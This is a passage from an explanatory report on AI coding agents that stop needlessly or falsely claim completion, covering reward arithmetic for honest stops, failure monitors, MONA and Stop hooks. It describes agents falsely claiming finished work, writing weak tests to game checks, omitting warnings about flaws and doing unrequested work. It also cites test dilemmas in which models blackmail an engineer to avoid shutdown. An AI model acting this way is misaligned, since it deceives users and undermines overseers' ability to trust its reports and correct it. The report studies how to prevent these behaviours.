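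It would also help to change what the agent believes about its situation while keeping the task the same, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about graders. Another way to do this is to suppress the model's representations of being tested, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8, and again use unrelated directions as a control. In both cases the tester should report right and needless stops separately, since an agent that believes nobody is testing it might make fewer right stops without making more needless ones, or the reverse.

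The most direct check is to compare the evaluation with ordinary use. Suppose resumption tests show that an agent stopped needlessly in 20% of a random sample of real sessions, but it does so in 5% of evaluation tasks. The agent's awareness of being tested might explain the gap, but so might longer jobs or vaguer requests in the real sessions. The tester can rebuild some of those sessions as evaluation tasks, with the same length and wording, and see whether the agent still stops needlessly.

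## Rewards and completion checks that leave room for honest stops

If a developer withholds reward for every stop to discourage needless ones, an agent that can't finish gains nothing by saying so, and its best option is to falsely claim completion. Generous rewards for honest stops encourage needless stops, because an agent can collect the reward without attempting the hard part of the task.

### What an honest stop should earn

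Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing the task. If it falsely claims to have finished, it also gets 1 if the grader misses the false claim, but −1 if the grader catches it. If it stops honestly, admitting that work remains and giving the true reason, it gets s.

If the grader catches 30% of false claims, a false claim earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. So s has to be above 0.4, or a stuck agent does better by lying.

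Now suppose the agent isn't stuck. Continuing carries a penalty of 0.1 for tokens and time and succeeds 60% of the time. If it fails, the agent makes an honest stop and earns s. Continuing therefore earns 0.6 + 0.4s − 0.1 on average, so if s is above about 0.83, the agent earns more by stopping immediately.

The developer can therefore set s anywhere between 0.4 and 0.83. But if the grader catches only 10% of false claims, a false claim earns 0.8 on average, and s must be between 0.80 and 0.83. Nobody knows an agent's chance of success precisely enough to target such a narrow range, so the developer should improve the checking before adjusting the reward.

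With c as the share of false claims caught, k as the cost of going on and p as its chance of success, the two limits are

1 − 2c < s < 1 − k/p.

There is room between them only if c is greater than k/2p, which is about 8% here. Harder jobs need better checking. If the user also wants the agent to attempt jobs with a 20% chance of success, s must be below 0.5, and the grader has to catch more than 25% of false claims.

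A heavier penalty can partly make up for a weak grader. If a caught false claim earns −5, catching 10% of false claims is enough to bring their average reward back down to 0.4. But graders also flag finished work by mistake. If the grader wrongly flags 3% of finished jobs, finishing earns only 0.82 on average and the upper limit for s drops to 0.65, which is still above 0.4. At 8%, the upper limit falls to 0.35, which is below 0.4, so no value of s works.

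Checking the agent's stated reasons discourages unnecessary stops. Suppose the grader gives no reward for a stop when it finds that the reason is false, and it catches half of the false reasons. With s at 0.8, an unnecessary stop with an invented reason gets an average reward of 0.4, compared with 0.82 for continuing. Without the check, the stop would get 0.8, almost as much as continuing. Matched pairs are good training tasks for this check because the developer planted the obstacle and knows whether it is real.

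### StopLoss: ending runs that will probably fail

*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a small separate model to monitor the agent's run and end it, like the outside monitors described earlier. The agent itself learns nothing, although the paper's subtitle describes teaching agents "to predict failure and stop early".

The researchers trained the monitor on finished runs from 4,867 coding tasks. They cut the runs into short windows, each containing a step count and the three most recent actions with their results. They labelled every window from a failed run "abort". They labelled windows from successful runs "continue", except at the last two steps, which they labelled "deliver". During a new run, the monitor reads the current window at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, and gives a probability for "abort". The harness ends the run if the average probability from five separately trained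 copies of the monitor passes a threshold, which the researchers set so that the monitor would stop at most 5% of a set of successful runs.

They then replayed recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified and on part of SWE-bench Pro, where runs cost more:

| Benchmark and model | Change in cost per solved task | Successful runs kept | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.0% |
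| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 72.2% | 43.5% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 91.6% | 19.8% |

Measuring cost per solved task makes these results look better than most users would find them. The 425 runs in the first row cost $28.44 in total. StopLoss saved about $1.55 of that but ended three runs that would have succeeded, so it paid off only if a working fix was worth less than about 50 cents, or if someone reran the stopped tasks.

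In the third row, the monitor ended 28% of the successful runs, far above its 5% target. Each of those stops was needless for the user, though the harness caused it, not the agent. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs may be part of the reason, since every extra check is another chance to cross the threshold. Likewise, an agent that has some chance of stopping at each step is more likely to stop during a longer run.

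A more capable monitor can still raise the cost per solved task. A monitor lowers that cost only if the share of spending it avoids exceeds the share it adds plus the share of successes it prevents. On Verified with Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 5 predicted failures better than any other monitor in the study. But it avoided 16% of the spending and added 45%, so each solved task cost about a third more.

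The study measured cost and success, but didn't examine whether the agents stopped unnecessarily when they chose to stop. Its labels would need changing before anyone used them to teach an agent when to stop, because a run that eventually fails may still have been worth attempting.

### Contextual Early Reward: paying for partial work

A pass-or-fail grader gives zero both to an attempt that reproduced the bug and found the faulty file and to one that only read unrelated files. A developer could instead give honest stops a reward between 0 and 1, based on the work done. Yao and colleagues, whose method for choosing among unfinished attempts came up earlier, trained a model this way, using what they call Contextual Early Reward.

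First, a strong model compares past attempts at a task with their test results and writes weighted criteria for that task. It keeps new criteria only if they bring the ranking of past attempts closer to the tests' ranking. In training, the agent makes several attempts at the task, and the harness cuts each off after 40 turns. A judge model scores every attempt against the criteria, and the agent learns from how far each score is above or below the group's average. If the attempts are too similar to rank, the trainer discards the group.

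For example, reproducing the bug might have a weight of 3, a correct fix 5, and checking that nothing else broke 2. An attempt that reproduced the bug and got halfway to a fix, but didn't check for other breakage, would score (3 × 1 + 5 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.55.

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks and tested it on 200 others, using three different splits. After training on the cut-off runs, it solved an average of 51.6% of the test tasks, compared with 49.7% after training on complete runs with the real tests and 44.5% before training. Training on the cut-off runs also used 52.7% fewer tokens. The 1.9-point lead is tentative because the published intervals, about one point either way, don't include variation between training runs.

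They measured only success and cost. Every attempt ended by turn 40, but the complete runs averaged about 60 turns, so the agent got little practice in deciding when a long job was finished.

The scores would also need adjusting to reward honest stops. The 0.55 in the example would work as a value for s because it falls between 0.4 and 0.83. But an agent that meets a locked folder at the first step would score near zero because it has done none of the listed work, and lying would again be the better choice. The criteria would have to include finding and reporting the obstacle. The judge's grades are also noisy, agreeing with the real tests on only 61% of the pairs of attempts that the tests could tell apart.

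### MONA: judging each step by itself

An agent can prepare for an easy finish long before it stops. In the migration, it might write tests at step 40 that cover only the simple modules, then declare the job done at step 420 because the tests pass. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, a strategy that earns reward only because at least two steps work together.

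In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for all the reward that follows it. If r is the reward at each step and T is the last step, the credit for step i is

r_i + r_{i+1} + … + r_T

(often with less weight on later rewards). So the weak tests at step 40 share in the reward at step 420. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, gives step i a credit of only

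r_i + a_i,

where a_i is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the job. The overseer can be a person or a model. Under MONA, writing weak tests pays only if the overseer approves of weak tests.

In the main coding experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a short programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended on the share of those tests it passed. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but very simple tests and code that did little beyond passing them. It scored highly in training but poorly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent, with the same graders, scored lower in training but did better on the separate tests. The researchers repeated each kind of training ten times. They also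 told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that training had something to improve, which makes the setting rather artificial.

The experiment had only two steps and no option to stop early. It is more relevant to agents that cut the job down early so that they can more easily report it as done later than to agents that end a run with a plausible excuse. Ending a run takes a single step, and MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking. Under MONA, later success also doesn't count in favour of carrying on, so whether an agent perseveres depends heavily on whether the overseer values perseverance.

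The overseer's approval can't come from a resumption test either. In another task, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what happened when a frozen model completed the job from that point, and the reward hacking came back. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they would try more monitoring first. They present MONA as preparation for agents whose plans people can't evaluate.

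### Length penalties and examples of thorough work

A length penalty suits a user if the deduction per token equals the token's price divided by the value that user places on success. Users value success differently, so no single penalty suits everyone. The developer could instead state a budget in each training task and set the penalty to match, so that the agent learns to respond to the budget.

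The closest evidence for this is the ProCredit experiment on removing a "length tax", which measured success and run length but not needless stops.

Another approach is to train the model to imitate transcripts in which an agent does the whole job, including the dull last part. The only evidence on stopping is Fu's remark that better examples reduce early stopping, and Fu gives no figures. The transcripts should include some well-founded stops, or the model may learn that every job ends in success.

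Results from a different problem suggest that examples alone may not help much. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on Claude models that misbehaved in invented dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of their tests without extra training. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of a model behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the transcripts also explained why the behaviour was right, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

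A transcript of thorough coding work could include the agent's reasons in the same way. Before module 27, the agent might write that the user asked for all 40 modules, that the tests catch mistakes with little effort, and that the next module doesn't require a decision. In the version with the missing date format, it would explain why guessing could damage other systems and why it can still migrate the 11 modules that don't handle dates.

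### Does training on the test case carry over?

An agent trained on long migrations until it stops quitting them may still quit literature searches. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on close copies of the test dilemmas improved the test results but not the results of separate automated audits. They consider this risky because the test no longer detects a problem that the model still has.

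Quite different material, conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked better. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies did, and also improved the audit results. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

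Nobody has shown that needless stopping responds in the same way. A habit of stopping may come from thousands of small rewards, unlike blackmail in a story, which is a rare and dramatic choice. But a developer could try a similar dataset, in which a user asks whether to hand in a half-finished report, or whether a contractor was right to stop, and the model weighs the facts. Whatever the training data, the developer should hold out some kinds of task and use them to test for needless stops and missed stops.

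Anthropic got a more encouraging result when it had Claude develop training fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Claude tuned each fix on several public benchmarks, and the best fixes also worked on benchmarks it hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks for each problem may have helped the fixes generalise, but the unseen benchmarks may also have been closer to the training material than Kutasov and colleagues' audits were.

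Anthropic's summary of the project doesn't include needless stopping among the problems it lists. Anthropic also didn't test whether the fixes persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That matters because such training may teach agents to stop early. The improvements in *Teaching Claude Why* did persist through later reinforcement learning, but they concerned misbehaviour in dilemmas.

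### What users can do without retraining

A user can decide in advance what counts as finished. Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* quotes Anthropic's reasoning that Claude then doesn't have to judge for itself what is "good enough". Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* recommends stating a measurable end result, how Claude should prove it, and anything that mustn't change along the way.

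For the migration, the condition might be that no file imports the old library, the full test suite passes, and every function keeps its signature. But an agent that needs to know the date format can't meet this condition honestly. The user should therefore also allow the agent to finish if every module still on the old library has an entry in `blocked.md` that names the decision needed or shows the failed command and its output.

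*Verify*, a short guide to coding agents, likewise advises asking for evidence such as test output, which the user can check faster than they could rerun everything. They can then look at a few entries in blocked.md without reading the whole transcript.

Smaller tasks may help too, since agents seem more likely to stop early on big jobs. The AI safety researcher who reported these early stops mostly worked around them by changing the harness and the instructions, but the problem tended to return at another level. An agent might finish each batch of five modules, while the agent that assigns the batches stops after the fifth batch. A script that works through a fixed list of modules avoids this, because no model controls when the work ends. These are the researcher's impressions and aren't backed by measurements.

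The best measurements come from *SCATE* (Gu, Nashid and Mesbah, 2026), which studied agents that write tests for existing code and often stop before testing the complicated parts. In one example, Google's Gemini CLI reported that it had "generated and verified" the tests for a piece of code. When the user asked about coverage, it replied that the tests ran only 42% of the lines and 31% of the branches (the alternative paths through the code).

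SCATE is a supervisor that measures coverage after each attempt. It then sends the agent back to continue as before, sends it back with a tool for analysing the untested code, or ends the job. It learns from a reward which choice is best in which situation:

- Ending the job earns 0.
- An attempt that raises coverage earns the share of the remaining gap it closed, multiplied by a bonus for complex code, minus its cost in dollars.
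- An attempt that doesn't raise coverage earns −0.5 minus its cost.

Suppose another attempt would cost $0.40 and, if it worked, would close half the gap and cover ten more decision points. A successful attempt would earn 0.5 × (1 + ln 11) − 0.4, or about 1.3, while a failed one would earn −0.9. On average, the attempt is worth making if its chance of working is above 41%. The actual supervisor accepts slightly lower chances, because it adds a bonus to choices with uncertain results.

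With SCATE, line coverage was 32.3% higher for Gemini CLI's tests and 6.0% higher for Claude Code's. Some of this must come from continuing after the agent would have stopped, but the analysis tool may also have helped, and the headline figures don't separate the two effects. Line coverage measures how much of the code the tests run, not whether they would catch a mistake in it. Still, coverage improved on a task where needless stopping was the known problem, and the supervisor can end the job when further attempts no longer help.

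### Checks that block the exit

Coverage is easy to measure, but many jobs need a more general check. In Claude Code, a user can set up a "Stop hook", which runs each time the agent tries to end its turn and can send it back to work with a reason. The hook can be a script, a question to a model, or a second agent that inspects the files. The `/goal` command is a simpler version for a single session. After each turn, a separate model (Claude Haiku by default) checks the conversation against the user's condition.

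| Check | What it goes by | Can it accept that the job is impossible? |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Whatever the user has it run or read | Only if the user writes that in |
| Model | The question and the data from the hook | Yes |
| Second agent | Files and commands | There is no such verdict |
| `/goal` | The conversation | Yes |

Anthropic notes that Stop hooks run whenever Claude finishes responding, even if the task isn't complete. So a script that only runs the tests will also block the agent from stopping to ask a sensible question about the date format. To allow such questions, the script would need to let the agent stop if blocked.md contains a new entry with the required evidence.

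The evaluator behind `/goal` can't run commands or open files. It can read the output of a test that the agent ran, but it can't verify a claim that the tests pass if the agent doesn't show the output. Using a script and a model together covers more than either alone, because a script is better for facts, such as whether the tests pass, and a model is better for judgements, such as whether a question really needs the user.

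Background work needs separate handling because the main agent may have nothing to do while it runs. After 30 minutes, Claude Code prompts the agent to read the output of the running tasks and to fix or stop any that are stuck. A similar reminder might have helped in the pull request session, though the subagents there had often already exited.

### Endless runs, extra work and missing warnings

A check that never accepts an honest stop can waste most of the money spent on a run. In *Knowing When to Stop: The Art of Making a Loop Converge*, an article for the investment firm a16z, Yoko Li (2026) describes asking Claude Code to get a perfect score of 100 from Lighthouse, a tool that rates web pages. Li had added a delay that the agent couldn't remove, which capped the score at about 89. The first $1.40 raised the score from 26 to 89, and the remaining $2.84, 67% of the total, didn't raise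 it further. Around the fifth try, Claude correctly said that the goal was impossible, but the evaluator sent it back 14 times.

This is one trial with a deliberately unreachable goal, so it doesn't show how often the evaluator gets such cases wrong. It does show that making an "impossible" verdict available doesn't guarantee the evaluator will use it when it should. On the same page without the delay, Claude reached 98 on its first try for $0.35.

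Anthropic warned in 2025 that a Stop hook could keep Claude Code running indefinitely. Claude Code now overrides a hook that has kept the agent from stopping eight times in a row, but only if the agent used no tools in between. An agent that keeps rerunning a test it can't pass is using tools, so it never triggers the override. A user can add "or stop after 20 turns" to the completion condition, but this works only if the evaluator applies it. A script can also track progress and return the job to the user after, say, five attempts without improvement.

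Such refusals could also affect training because, as Li points out, developers can turn records of these loops into training data. If they reward only runs that meet the condition, an agent that correctly reports an impossible goal gets no reward, as if s were zero.

Pressure to continue can also lead an agent to do work nobody asked for. If the condition is vague, such as "make the code production-ready", an agent that mustn't stop can always add another feature. The developer of weather-forecasting software whose agent acted without permission hadn't seen how the models were trained, but suspected that earlier ones gave up too easily and that training then overcorrected by pushing later ones towards never stopping. A user can limit this extra work by adding to the condition that nothing outside the 40 modules may change.

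Li also mentions an agent that satisfied a completion check without meeting its purpose. Even a check that works as intended can encourage an agent to omit warnings. If a remark like "two of these tests sometimes fail" leads the evaluator to demand another round, an agent that leaves it out finishes sooner. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that downplay problems or don't mention them, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This is one author's experience and doesn't establish that penalties for stopping cause the behavior.

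In training, the same arithmetic applies to warnings as to honest stops. If the grader catches 30% of hidden flaws and scores them like false completion claims, work with an openly reported flaw has to earn more than 0.4, or the agent does better by hiding the flaw. If the grader catches only 10%, the reported flaw has to earn more than 0.8. Outside training, the harness can have the agent write its warnings in a separate file for the user, which the completion evaluator never reads. The agent then has less reason to keep quiet about the two unreliable tests, because mentioning them there doesn't lead to another round of work.
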